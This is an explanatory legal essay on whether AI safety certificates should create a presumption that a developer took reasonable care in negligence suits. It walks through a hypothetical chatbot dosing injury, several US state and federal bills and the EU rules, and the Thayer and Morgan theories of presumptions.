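# What Evidence Should Overcome a Presumption That an AI Developer Acted Reasonably

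## Negligence, burdens of proof and AI safety certificates

Under United States negligence law, a person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue for money. The injured person, the plaintiff, normally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Some AI bills would give developers of AI models extra protection. If an independent body had certified a model as safe, a court would presume that its developer took reasonable care, meaning the care that a sensible firm would take in the circumstances. The presumption would hold until the plaintiff rebutted it with enough contrary evidence. It is hard to say what evidence should be enough.

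In a hypothetical case, a woman recovering from dental surgery asks a chatbot whether she can take acetaminophen with a cold remedy. The chatbot says she can and gives a dose that doesn't account for the acetaminophen already in the cold remedy. Four days later she is in hospital with liver failure. A month before the chatbot's release, the developer had received a certificate from a body licensed by the state to assess AI systems. But documents obtained in discovery show that the developer's staff had tested the model on 500 dosing questions before the certificate was issued. In 60 of its answers, the model missed an ingredient that appeared in both medicines. An engineer proposed linking the model to a verified drug database, but nobody acted on the proposal.

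The certificate suggests that the developer was careful, but the test suggests that it was not. Which prevails depends partly on how strong each is as evidence and partly on the rules about who has to prove what.

### Tests, system cards and certificates

The 500 questions were an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with set tasks and a way of scoring them. An evaluation gives a rate, here 12 per cent, but only for questions like the ones in the test. A red-team exercise is less structured: people or other AI models act as an attacker or a reckless user and try whatever they think might make the model misbehave. One success proves that a failure can happen but gives little idea how often it will. Red-teamers often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should block. One example is a request for weapon instructions disguised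 as a scene from a novel. The woman with the cold remedy used no jailbreak and got a bad answer to an ordinary question.

Many developers publish a system card with a new model. The card is the developer's own account of how it tested the model, what it found and which weaknesses remain. A certificate is an outside body's finding that a model or system meets a stated safety standard; some laws call it a verification or an audit. A private body that a state licenses or designates to do this work is called an independent verification organization, or IVO. A certificate covers only what its standard covers, so a chatbot can be properly certified and still be bad at drug doses if the standard didn't address them.

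The case for certificates starts from doubts about how well courts judge reasonable care. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, argues that courts decide what care was due only after someone has been harmed, and that they leave the decision to judges and jurors without expertise, who may have to assess a company's choice of tests ten years after the event. Fathom has a stake in the matter, but Choi (2024), who wants more negligence claims against developers, partly agrees. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* concedes that reasonable care works less well as a standard where practitioners disagree, and that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have achieved little.

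### What the plaintiff has to prove

Lawyers usually divide negligence into four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, the breach caused the injury, and the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists three: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides it. The jury decides breach whenever reasonable people could differ about it.

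A presumption of reasonable care concerns breach and does not affect duty, damage or causation. Duty is seldom hard to establish. Courts now define it broadly, Choi writes, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, although a developer might deny owing a duty to remote victims whom it could not foresee. Damage is clear in the invented case because liver failure is a bodily injury (lost profits alone would often not count). Causation may be harder, because the developer can argue that the drug database would not have changed the answer she received.

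The test for breach is objective. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his haystack might catch fire, but he thought they were wrong. The hay ignited, the fire damaged nearby buildings, and the court held him liable, however sincere his opinion. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, use the case to introduce the "reasonable person", the imaginary careful citizen against whom the law measures everyone. According to Choi, an AI developer could not plead ignorance of a technique in common use either, though the law would not expect it to have adopted cutting-edge research. Showing that the whole industry behaves the same way is not a complete answer either, a point that lawyers trace to *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without radios.

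Chatbot cases have begun to test these ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son's harmful dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. Fathom reports that the court let her negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks when they released it. The ruling suggests that what a developer knew may matter a great deal, though it did not decide whether these developers were negligent.

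### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough concerns a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby could have kept her afloat if anyone had known that she was leaking, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether his absence was the barge owner's fault. Hand made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

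B < P × L

Suppose the chatbot answers 20 million dosing questions a year, one answer in two million leads to a serious liver injury, and each injury costs $500,000. The expected loss is ten injuries, or $5 million, a year. If the link to the drug database costs $1 million a year and would prevent nearly all of these injuries, the developer should have installed it. If there had been no internal test and the developer had good reason to think the risk was a hundred times smaller, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year, and doing without the link would look reasonable. The internal test matters because it raises the probability of injury, P, that a careful developer would have used.

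How much of the risk the precaution removes also matters. A link that prevented one injury in ten would save $500,000 a year, half its cost. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, allows for precautions that remove only part of the risk. Its primary factors, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would "eliminate or reduce" the risk. The word "foreseeable" rules out hindsight, so only the figures available when the developer made its choice count.

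The formula is a poor description of what juries do. Even in *Carroll Towing*, Hand did no arithmetic. He mentioned the short January days and how busy the harbour was in wartime, and concluded that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, Richard Wright counted eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades on the federal bench, and found that Hand did not use it to decide the negligence question in any of them.

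Most jurors never hear of the Hand formula. California's basic instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces as *401. Basic Standard of Care*, tells them only to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Wisconsin's instruction, which appears in CALI's textbook chapter *Negligence*, has no formula either. There are exceptions, such as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), which covers accidents on dangerous property and gives jurors a list of factors close to Hand's three. But Gilles's *On Determining Negligence* (2001) found a large gap between the usual instructions and the opinions of appeal courts, which tend to explain negligence in terms of costs and benefits. Grady's *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) instead treats cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries may decide,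 and on that view it is mostly a tool for judges.

Jaeger (2021) complained in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that scholars had long had more theory than data on how jurors think. Jaeger's experiments in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* test how well the economic view and a rival view drawn from Kant's moral philosophy capture the way lay people judge reasonableness.

### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

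The phrase "burden of proof" covers two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the judge to let a jury decide it; section 110 of the California Evidence Code (2025) describes this as enough to avoid an adverse ruling on the issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, and whoever bears it loses if they remain undecided. (California's Evidence Code section 115 keeps the name "burden of proof" for this second duty alone.)

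Suppose the woman's lawyers had her hospital records but no evidence of how the developer built or tested the chatbot. The judge could well end the case without asking the jury, because she had not met her burden of production. Suppose instead that they produce the internal test, the developer replies with its own evidence, and the jurors cannot make up their minds. She has met her burden of production but still loses on the burden of persuasion, because section 521 of the California Evidence Code (2025) requires the party who alleges a lack of care to prove it.

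A standard of proof sets how sure the jurors must be. The ordinary civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries, explains as "more probably true than not true". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, for which the circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* requires a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Choi puts a preponderance at anything over 50 per cent. Courts have not agreed on a figure for clear and convincing evidence, but a juror who thought it 60 per cent likely that the developer was careless would find for the woman under the lower standard and against her under the higher.

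A plaintiff must prove that the AI developer was careless whether or not the developer has a safety certificate. A presumption of reasonable care therefore makes the plaintiff's task harder only if it requires stronger proof than usual, such as clear and convincing evidence, or a particular kind of evidence.

### Presumptions and similar rules

California's Evidence Code section 600 defines a presumption as an assumption of fact that the law requires once a party has established some other fact. A presumption is not itself evidence. In the usual example, which vLex gives, proof that someone mailed a letter (the basic fact) establishes that the addressee received it (the presumed fact), unless the addressee brings evidence that it never came. In the AI bills, the certificate is the basic fact and reasonable care is the presumed fact.

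A permissible inference is weaker, because the jury may draw the conclusion but need not. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, jurors may infer that somebody inside was careless. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", and in California it begins as a presumption. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* explains that the presumption no longer applies once the defendant brings evidence of having taken care. Under Evidence Code section 646, the jury may still draw the inference if it finds the underlying facts persuasive.

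An affirmative defence requires the defendant to prove a further fact that defeats or reduces the claim. For example, the developer might show that the woman ignored a plain warning on the medicine box. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) would require the developer to prove both that she was negligent and that her negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. The jury would then decide her percentage share of the responsibility, and the judge would reduce her damages by that percentage. An immunity goes further and bars the claim however careless the defendant was. For example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from suits that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. Choi doubts that it covers chatbots, whose output comes from the AI system and not from another user.

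Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself, so a driver who hits someone at night with the headlights off cannot argue that driving without them was reasonable. California's Evidence Code section 669 (2016) turns the doctrine into a presumption that applies if the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the injury arose from the kind of event the law aimed to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the law aimed to protect.

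Safety laws set a floor, and a firm that obeys them can still be negligent unless the legislature has provided otherwise. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms and found much the same for technical standards. Courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive, and they rarely treated non-compliance as enough by itself. The sample is fairly small, as Hurwitz and Lu admit, but it gives little reason to expect judges to presume reasonable care from a certificate on their own initiative. A developer who wants that presumption will most likely need a statute.

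The effect of the internal test depends on how the statute frames the certificate. If the certificate supports only an inference, the jurors weigh it together with the test. If it raises a presumption, they must find that the developer took reasonable care unless the test is enough to rebut the presumption. How much evidence is enough depends partly on whether the court follows Thayer's or Morgan's theory of presumptions. If certification is an affirmative defence, the developer must prove that it meets the terms of the defence. If certification confers immunity, even a damning test makes no difference unless the statute contains an exception.

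### Where care is not the issue

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is liable to anyone injured, however good its inspections were. A presumption that the manufacturer took reasonable care would not help it, because the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Supporters of strict liability for AI argue that it would push developers to use what they know about reducing harm, since they would pay for any harm they failed to prevent. Choi replies that this works only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost, and that strict liability otherwise just penalizes them.

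The line between negligence and strict product liability is less clear in practice. Product liability law also covers defective designs and inadequate warnings, and in those cases many courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer chose sensibly. Cupp and Polage, who studied the difference using mock jurors, describe a growing suspicion among commentators that the choice between the two labels in such cases is largely rhetorical. A safety certificate could therefore be used as evidence in a design case that the design was reasonable, even where no presumption applied.

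It is also unsettled whether a chatbot is a "product". Choi points out that teams of people manage and service AI systems continually after release, which makes them look more like a service, and services generally fall under negligence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), a plaintiff who sues in negligence over a product must still prove that the defendant was negligent in designing or making it. If the court did treat the chatbot as a product, the woman's lawyers could claim both that its design was defective and that its developer was careless, and a presumption of reasonable care would apply directly only to the carelessness claim.

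## What AI laws and bills would give a certified developer

Depending on the statute's wording, a certificate could end an injury claim at once, raise a presumption that the plaintiff has to rebut, or go to the jury with the rest of the evidence. California considered all three in a single bill. In March 2025, Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney wrote and Fathom sponsored, made certification a defence. A presumption replaced the defence that spring, but the bill contained neither when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota contain a presumption that, as written, protects developers more than the one California dropped.

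### A defence to everything except intentional misconduct

The version of SB 813 dated 26 March 2025 offered the strongest protection. It relied on private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), that the attorney general would designate. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a defendant sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model would have an affirmative defence if the model was certified by an MRO at the time of the injury. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

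The defendant had to prove only that it was certified, and the staff described the result as "near total immunity". In the case of the woman with liver failure, the developer would have won by producing its certificate. Her lawyers could have shown that the developer's employees knew about the dosing errors and did nothing. That might be careless or even reckless, but nothing in the documents suggests that anyone meant to hurt her.

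Companies that had only bought the model could also use the defence. The staff gave the example of a fleet operator that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on public streets anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the operator or the developer liable.

The defence also did not depend on what the certifier had examined. An MRO could design its plan for one part of the AI market, but the staff pointed out that nothing stopped it from certifying models outside that part. A certificate based mostly on cybersecurity tests could therefore have defeated a claim about drug doses. Timing was another problem, because the defence depended only on whether the certificate was in force on the day of the harm. Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, gave the example of an armed AI drone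 that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would keep its defence even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* comes close to that defence in strength, but its drafters tied the protection much more tightly to the certifier's work. Representative Ty Mathews introduced it in December 2025. Nobody would have to seek verification, the bill's word for certification, as Maisva (2026) notes in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary. A developer that did so could benefit from a "rebuttable presumption against liability" on three conditions:

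- A licensed IVO had verified the model or application at the time of the injury.
- The injury arose from a risk that the IVO had a licence to verify, and the IVO had verified the model for that risk.
- If the licence covered only certain market segments, the model belonged to one of them.

The condition about risk narrows the protection most. Under the bill, the attorney general licenses an IVO only for named risks. For each risk, the IVO's plan must define an acceptable level of mitigation and give measurable targets. The woman's lawyers would therefore check the licence first. If it covered help with weapons and cyberattacks but not errors in medical advice, the presumption would not arise and she would have an ordinary negligence case. If it used a vague term such as "harmful health content", the two sides would have to argue about whether that included a wrong dose of acetaminophen.

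When the presumption arises, it is broader than a presumption of reasonable care. The bill applies to any civil claim for personal injury or property damage, and it presumes that the defendant is not liable. Under that wording, a developer could use the presumption against a claim that the chatbot was a defective product, even though the plaintiff might not have to prove carelessness. The bill also refers to "the defendant" rather than the developer, so a hospital or app company that deployed a verified model could probably use the presumption too.

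To rebut the presumption, the plaintiff must show that the defendant did at least one of six things:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions about the model or its risks;
- failed to keep to what it had told the IVO;
- failed to meet a condition on which the IVO had expressly based the verification;
- failed to tell the IVO about newly identified risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, material changes in the model's risks, or anything else the IVO's rules required it to disclose;
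- failed to carry out corrective action that the IVO had prescribed.

Every item on the list concerns either misconduct that is at least reckless or how the defendant dealt with the IVO, so ordinary carelessness does not qualify. Suppose the developer had shown the IVO all 500 dosing questions and the 60 bad answers, and the IVO had verified the model without asking for changes. Even if the woman persuaded every juror that a sensible firm would have linked the chatbot to a drug database, on the natural reading of the bill she would still lose unless she could prove that ignoring the test was reckless. The engineer's proposal would not count as corrective action because it came from inside the company.

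Her position would be much better if the developer had withheld the test from the IVO, since that could be a material omission, a failure to disclose, or both. But she would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance, both the concealment and that it was a "proximate cause" of her injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. She would have to connect her liver failure to what the developer failed to tell the IVO, rather than to the missing database as in an ordinary negligence claim. She might do so by showing that an IVO with the full results would have insisted on a fix.

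Rebutting the presumption would not win the plaintiff the case. The bill has no rule for what happens next, so presumably she would still have to prove negligence in the usual way.

If a verified model causes a material harm of the type the IVO set out to prevent, the attorney general must revoke the IVO's licence, although the bill allows the IVO a chance to fix the problem where the public interest requires it. The woman's injury could put the IVO out of business without removing the developer's protection against her claim, because the presumption depends on whether the verification was valid when she was hurt.

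The bill has made little progress. Its page on the Ohio House of Representatives' website, *House Bill 628*, lists two committee hearings in March 2026, at which supporters including Fathom and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield testified. The House had not passed it by late July, according to FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*. The bill will lapse when the legislative session closes at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

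The Minnesota Legislature's bill *SF 4636* (March 2026) has the same presumption against liability and the same three conditions, but it has no rule on how to rebut the presumption, no list of misconduct, and no mention of clear and convincing evidence. A court would have to apply the state's general law on presumptions, under which ordinary evidence of carelessness might well be enough. Minnesota's presumption could therefore be far weaker than Ohio's, even though the operative sentence is almost identical.

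Minnesota's bill would also help plaintiffs find out what happened during certification by requiring IVOs to keep every document about an assessment for ten years. Ohio's ten-year rule covers only the documents behind an IVO's annual report, which consists largely of aggregated results. That difference could decide a case in Ohio, where most ways of rebutting the presumption depend on what the developer told the IVO.

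### A presumption of due care

In response to the staff's criticism, McNerney agreed to replace the defence in California's bill with a much weaker protection, a "rebuttable presumption of due care". It covered only the developer, and only on the question of care. The plaintiff could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the next version, which used the phrase "exercised reasonable care" but kept the same test for overcoming the presumption.

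A plaintiff's evidence was not limited to a list of misconduct, and it did not have to meet a higher standard of proof. The internal dosing test would very likely have been enough to overcome the presumption, because it is contrary to the idea that the developer took care. The words "the court" suggest that a judge would decide this point before the jury considered the case. The wording would have allowed the judge either to accept any document that pointed towards carelessness or to weigh it against the certificate first. Once the presumption fell, the woman would have had to prove negligence by a preponderance of the evidence, as she would have if the developer had never sought a certificate.

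A developer would have gained very little from this presumption, because it mattered most against a plaintiff with no evidence of carelessness, who would normally lose anyway. The appropriations committee nevertheless warned that it might encourage additional claims and make trials more complex. The second warning is plausible, since the parties would have had another issue to argue about, but it is harder to see why a rule that favours defendants would attract plaintiffs.

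Colorado had already enacted a presumption in similar words. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If a developer complied with the Act's rules on documentation and disclosure, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The presumption did not require an outside certificate. It applied only when the state's attorney general brought an enforcement action, and the Act gave individuals no right to sue under it, so the presumption would not have helped a developer facing an injury claim like the woman's. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 while it argued over how to rewrite it.

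### The law California passed

SB 813 stalled in 2025. In Axios' *Bill spotlight*, published that autumn, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection. By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and proposed a state commission that would write AI safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that McNerney then agreed to several changes after feedback from interested groups, including a new clause on lawsuits. The final law kept that clause, with some rewording, but dropped the commission.

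The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies to any action alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. In such an action, the fact that someone has performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit creates no presumption, and the plaintiff needs no special kind of evidence. In the woman's case, the jury would hear about both the audit and the 500 questions and decide how much weight to give each.

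This is close to what courts would probably have done without the statute. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed technology cases and found that judges almost never treated compliance with a technical standard as conclusive. The clause does make it equally difficult for a plaintiff to argue that an audit is irrelevant and for a developer to argue that it is conclusive. Another provision protects developers from liability based solely on failing to comply with a standard under the law.

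The clause makes the performance of an audit relevant, whether or not the model passed. If an auditor had found and criticised the dosing errors, the woman's lawyers could rely on the clause as easily as the developer's could. The clause also does not require an IVO to have done the audit, although much of the law is about designating IVOs. The Assembly committee's draft referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words. The law's definition of a "covered AI audit" concerns the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could find a developer's procedures satisfactory without asking the chatbot any questions about dosing.

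Developers may have to wait to use the clause. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria for designating IVOs and identify the existing standards those criteria draw on. Until it has identified a standard, nobody can perform an audit "in accordance with" one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the press release from McNerney's office, presents the law as a voluntary framework for assessing risk and does not mention liability.

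### Laws that leave injury claims alone

Virginia's bill on IVOs never gave developers any protection from lawsuits. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) began in January as a licensing scheme with no clause on liability. A February substitute added one, but it protected the state, its technology agency and their officials from claims over AI systems, whether or not an IVO had verified the systems. The version the governor signed in April, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Fathom welcomed it as the first state law to advance the IVO idea.

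The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give civil liability protection to the certifier rather than the developer. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

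If such a disaster happened, victims could not sue the IVO unless its wilful misconduct had proximately caused death or serious physical injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not get documents from the IVO through discovery until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill's section on verification gives the developer no defence or presumption. Ohio's bill protects the developer but does not protect the IVO. A single case of liver failure would also fall outside the federal assessment because it would not meet the catastrophic-risk threshold.

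The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A summary by BillTrack50 suggests that it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A presumption like Ohio's imposes no duty on developers, so the Act might not override it.

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, regulators must presume that a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them and whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption helps a company show a regulator that it has obeyed the Act, but it does not require a court to presume that the company took reasonable care towards someone it injured.

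That person would sue under national tort law or under the EU's rules on defective products. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, the court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Complying with such requirements does not create a presumption that the product was safe.

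### The dispute over legal protection

Certification is voluntary, and the argument for rewarding it starts there. A developer that seeks a certificate pays for the assessment, opens its records to outsiders and may have to change its product. In return, as Axios described the plan, companies that meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety would get protection from "certain levels of legal risk". Freedman argued that this would leave less risk in the system than the industry's usual standard does. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 in 2025 said that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that companies need "legal and regulatory clarity". McNerney put more emphasis on the standards, arguing that independent experts could update them without burdening developers with red tape.

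The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also liked the idea of independent experts checking developers' work, but doubted that the checks needed a legal reward. A certificate might already be worth having because business customers, consumers and government buyers would trust it. They argued that removing liability would also remove a certified developer's main financial reason to look for new dangers. A company that deployed a certified model would have a reason not to look at all, because if it didn't look, nobody could show that it had caused harm intentionally.

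That criticism applies more to the March 2025 defence than to Ohio's bill, which partly addresses it. Ohio's IVOs must monitor verified models continuously, order corrections and withdraw verification from developers that do not cooperate. A developer that discovers a danger and hides it can lose the presumption. But the staff's point about developers not looking for risks still has some force. The duty to disclose covers "newly identified" risks and "known" shortcomings, so a developer that avoids testing for drug interactions has nothing to disclose. Whether it must run that test depends on the IVO's own rules.

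The staff also predicted a race to the bottom, in which certifiers loosen their standards to compete for developers' business. They noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to become an MRO. Supporters can point to the penalties for careless certifiers, and the law that California eventually passed bars IVOs from accepting any payment that depends on the result of an assessment. This stops a developer from buying a favourable result directly, but the developer can still switch certifiers the next year. There is little experience to show how serious the problem would be. In a letter about a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

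Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the protection was unnecessary if a certifier's standards are good, because a developer can already tell the jury that it met them. If the standards are poor, the group argued, it would be unjust for an injured person to lose a claim because of them. Fathom responds with its broader complaint about negligence law, that jurors without technical knowledge decide years later what a developer should have done. If a certificate is only evidence, the developer still faces uncertainty about what those jurors will decide.

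Both sides have a point, and they disagree mainly about who should bear the loss when a certifier makes a mistake. Under a strong presumption, the injured person bears it, even though she had no say in choosing the certifier and probably never heard of it. If the certificate is only evidence, the developer bears it. That seems fairer when the developer knew something the certifier did not, and harsher when the developer disclosed everything and followed instructions.

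Legislatures can make audits compulsory instead of giving developers an incentive to volunteer for them. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest developers. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires large developers of frontier models to hire independent auditors every year. The Assembly committee noted that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. Companies that must be audited need no reward for volunteering, so the main argument for a liability shield does not apply to them.

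The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed California's SB 813 in 2025, even though it then offered developers a legal defence. They objected that criteria such as "heightened care" were vague and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. By July 2026, the bill had lost nearly all of its legal benefits for developers. Both groups still had objections, Consumer Attorneys of California was no longer listed as an opponent, and Fathom was still the sponsor.

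## Two theories of what a presumption does

Ohio's bill lists what a plaintiff must show to rebut its presumption, but Minnesota's has no such list. Where a statute doesn't specify what is required, courts apply the general law of presumptions, which owes much to two Harvard professors. James Bradley Thayer, who taught evidence in the late nineteenth century, thought a presumption should only require the other side to produce some evidence. Edmund Morgan, a generation later, thought it should also require the other side to convince the jury.

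### The borrowed truck

In one of Morgan's examples, a truck hits someone while its owner is elsewhere. Suppose the injured person sues the owner and must prove that the driver had permission to use the truck. In some states, proof that the defendant owned the truck raises a presumption of permission. The owner then testifies that the driver took it without asking.

Under Thayer's theory, which lawyers call the "bursting bubble" theory, the presumption disappears as soon as the owner gives that testimony, even if no juror believes it. Justice Sullivan (2006), in *Richard & Gail Schultz v. Ford Motor Company*, explains that the presumption's only effect is to make the opponent produce enough evidence to avoid a directed verdict, in which the judge decides the point without the jury. The burden of production moves to the owner, but the burden of persuasion stays with the injured person. If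 the only evidence of permission is that the defendant owned the truck, and the judge thinks that is too little for a reasonable jury to find permission, the owner wins even if the testimony was unconvincing.

Under Morgan's theory, the owner has to persuade the jurors that the driver did not have permission. The two theories give the same result if the jurors believe the owner. If they think the owner is lying, the injured person wins under Morgan's theory but may lose under Thayer's. If they find the two stories equally likely, the injured person wins under Morgan's theory and loses under Thayer's.

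Thayer's followers reasoned that a presumption is not evidence, so it has no effect once real evidence is introduced. *Presumptions* (Helman, 1944), a review of the debate, adds that Thayer still let jurors draw ordinary inferences from the underlying facts, such as that people who drive other people's trucks usually have permission. Thayer was also less strict than many of his followers. He wrote that the amount of evidence needed to meet a presumption "is determined by no fixed rule" and could range from enough to call for an answer to enough to exclude all doubt. Ohio's demand for clear and convincing evidence would fit within that range.

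Morgan's main objection was that Thayer's rule made presumptions too easy to destroy. A court or legislature creates a presumption for a reason, yet under Thayer's rule one self-interested witness could cancel it. Morgan gave the example of a New York father who had let his son drive the family car only on Long Island. The son had an accident in Manhattan, and the injured person's only evidence of consent was a statutory presumption. Father and son both testified that Manhattan was forbidden. Thayer's rule would have required a verdict for the father, but New York's highest court left the question of consent to the jury.

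Morgan also thought his proposal was modest. The burden of persuasion matters only when jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, so shifting it gives a presumption just enough weight to break a tie. Morgan told the American Law Institute in 1941, "If a presumption is worth creating it is worth that much value."

In earlier articles, Morgan had argued that a presumption's effect should depend on the reason for it. The presumption that someone missing for seven years has died is mostly a convenience and need not shift the burden of persuasion. The presumption that a railway was careless when a wreck injures its passengers has stronger support, because the railway can more easily find out what happened, wrecks usually involve carelessness, and the law is meant to make railways take great care. Morgan would therefore have made the railway persuade the jury that it was careful.

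Those reasons give uneven support to a presumption in favour of certified AI developers. Access to evidence counts against it, because the developer has the test results and internal messages, while the injured user does not. Probability supports it only if certified developers have usually been careful. The best argument, which its supporters make, is that the protection encourages developers to submit to outside scrutiny.

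The 1941 debate was about a model code of evidence that Morgan was drafting for the Institute. Law teachers on the committee mostly supported Morgan, while the judges preferred Thayer's rule because it was simpler to apply. Morgan's draft was already a compromise. It shifted the burden of persuasion only if the basic fact was some evidence of the presumed fact, because the Supreme Court had struck down a presumption against a railway for lacking that connection. Judge Augustus Hand said he had been "converted, reconverted, unconverted, deceived, disillusioned" on the subject. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, begged the members not to send the rule back for more drafting. They chose Thayer's version by 59 votes to 42.

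### What the rules of evidence provide

Congress debated the same question in the 1970s. The Supreme Court's draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 301 followed Morgan. The House Judiciary Committee, which Sullivan quotes, thought the bursting bubble gave presumptions "too slight an effect" and Morgan's approach gave them "too great a force". The final rule is essentially Thayer's, according to *Federal Rule 301*, a treatise section on its history. *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* now requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence to rebut it, but leaves the burden of persuasion with whoever had it originally.

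The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough. Courts ask whether a reasonable jury could find from the evidence that the presumed fact is untrue, and Idaho has put a similar test into its own *Rule 301*. After a presumption disappears, jurors may still hear about the facts behind it. According to the congressional conference committee's notes, quoted in The Laboratorium's *Splitting Hairs* (2004), the judge can tell jurors that they may "infer" the presumed fact, but not that they may "presume" it.

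Minnesota follows the same approach. Under the official comment on its rule, a presumption "has no further function at the trial" once the opponent produces enough evidence to justify a contrary finding. A court would probably treat the presumption in Minnesota's AI bill this way, so the internal dosing test would remove the presumption and the certificate would remain as ordinary evidence.

State rules like these matter more to an injury claim than the federal rule does. Federal Rule of Evidence 302 requires a federal court hearing a state-law claim to give a presumption the effect that state law gives it. A developer therefore could not change the effect of a state's certificate by moving the case to federal court.

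Indiana's *Rule 301* (2014) begins like the federal rule but adds a sentence: "A presumption has continuing effect even though contrary evidence is received." The Indiana Supreme Court adopted an earlier version of that sentence in the 1990s at the suggestion of the Indiana Trial Lawyers Association, whose members include many lawyers who represent injured people. The association complained that an opponent could otherwise destroy a presumption with "dubious and minimal" evidence. The best-known use of the sentence, however, has been to help a car manufacturer.

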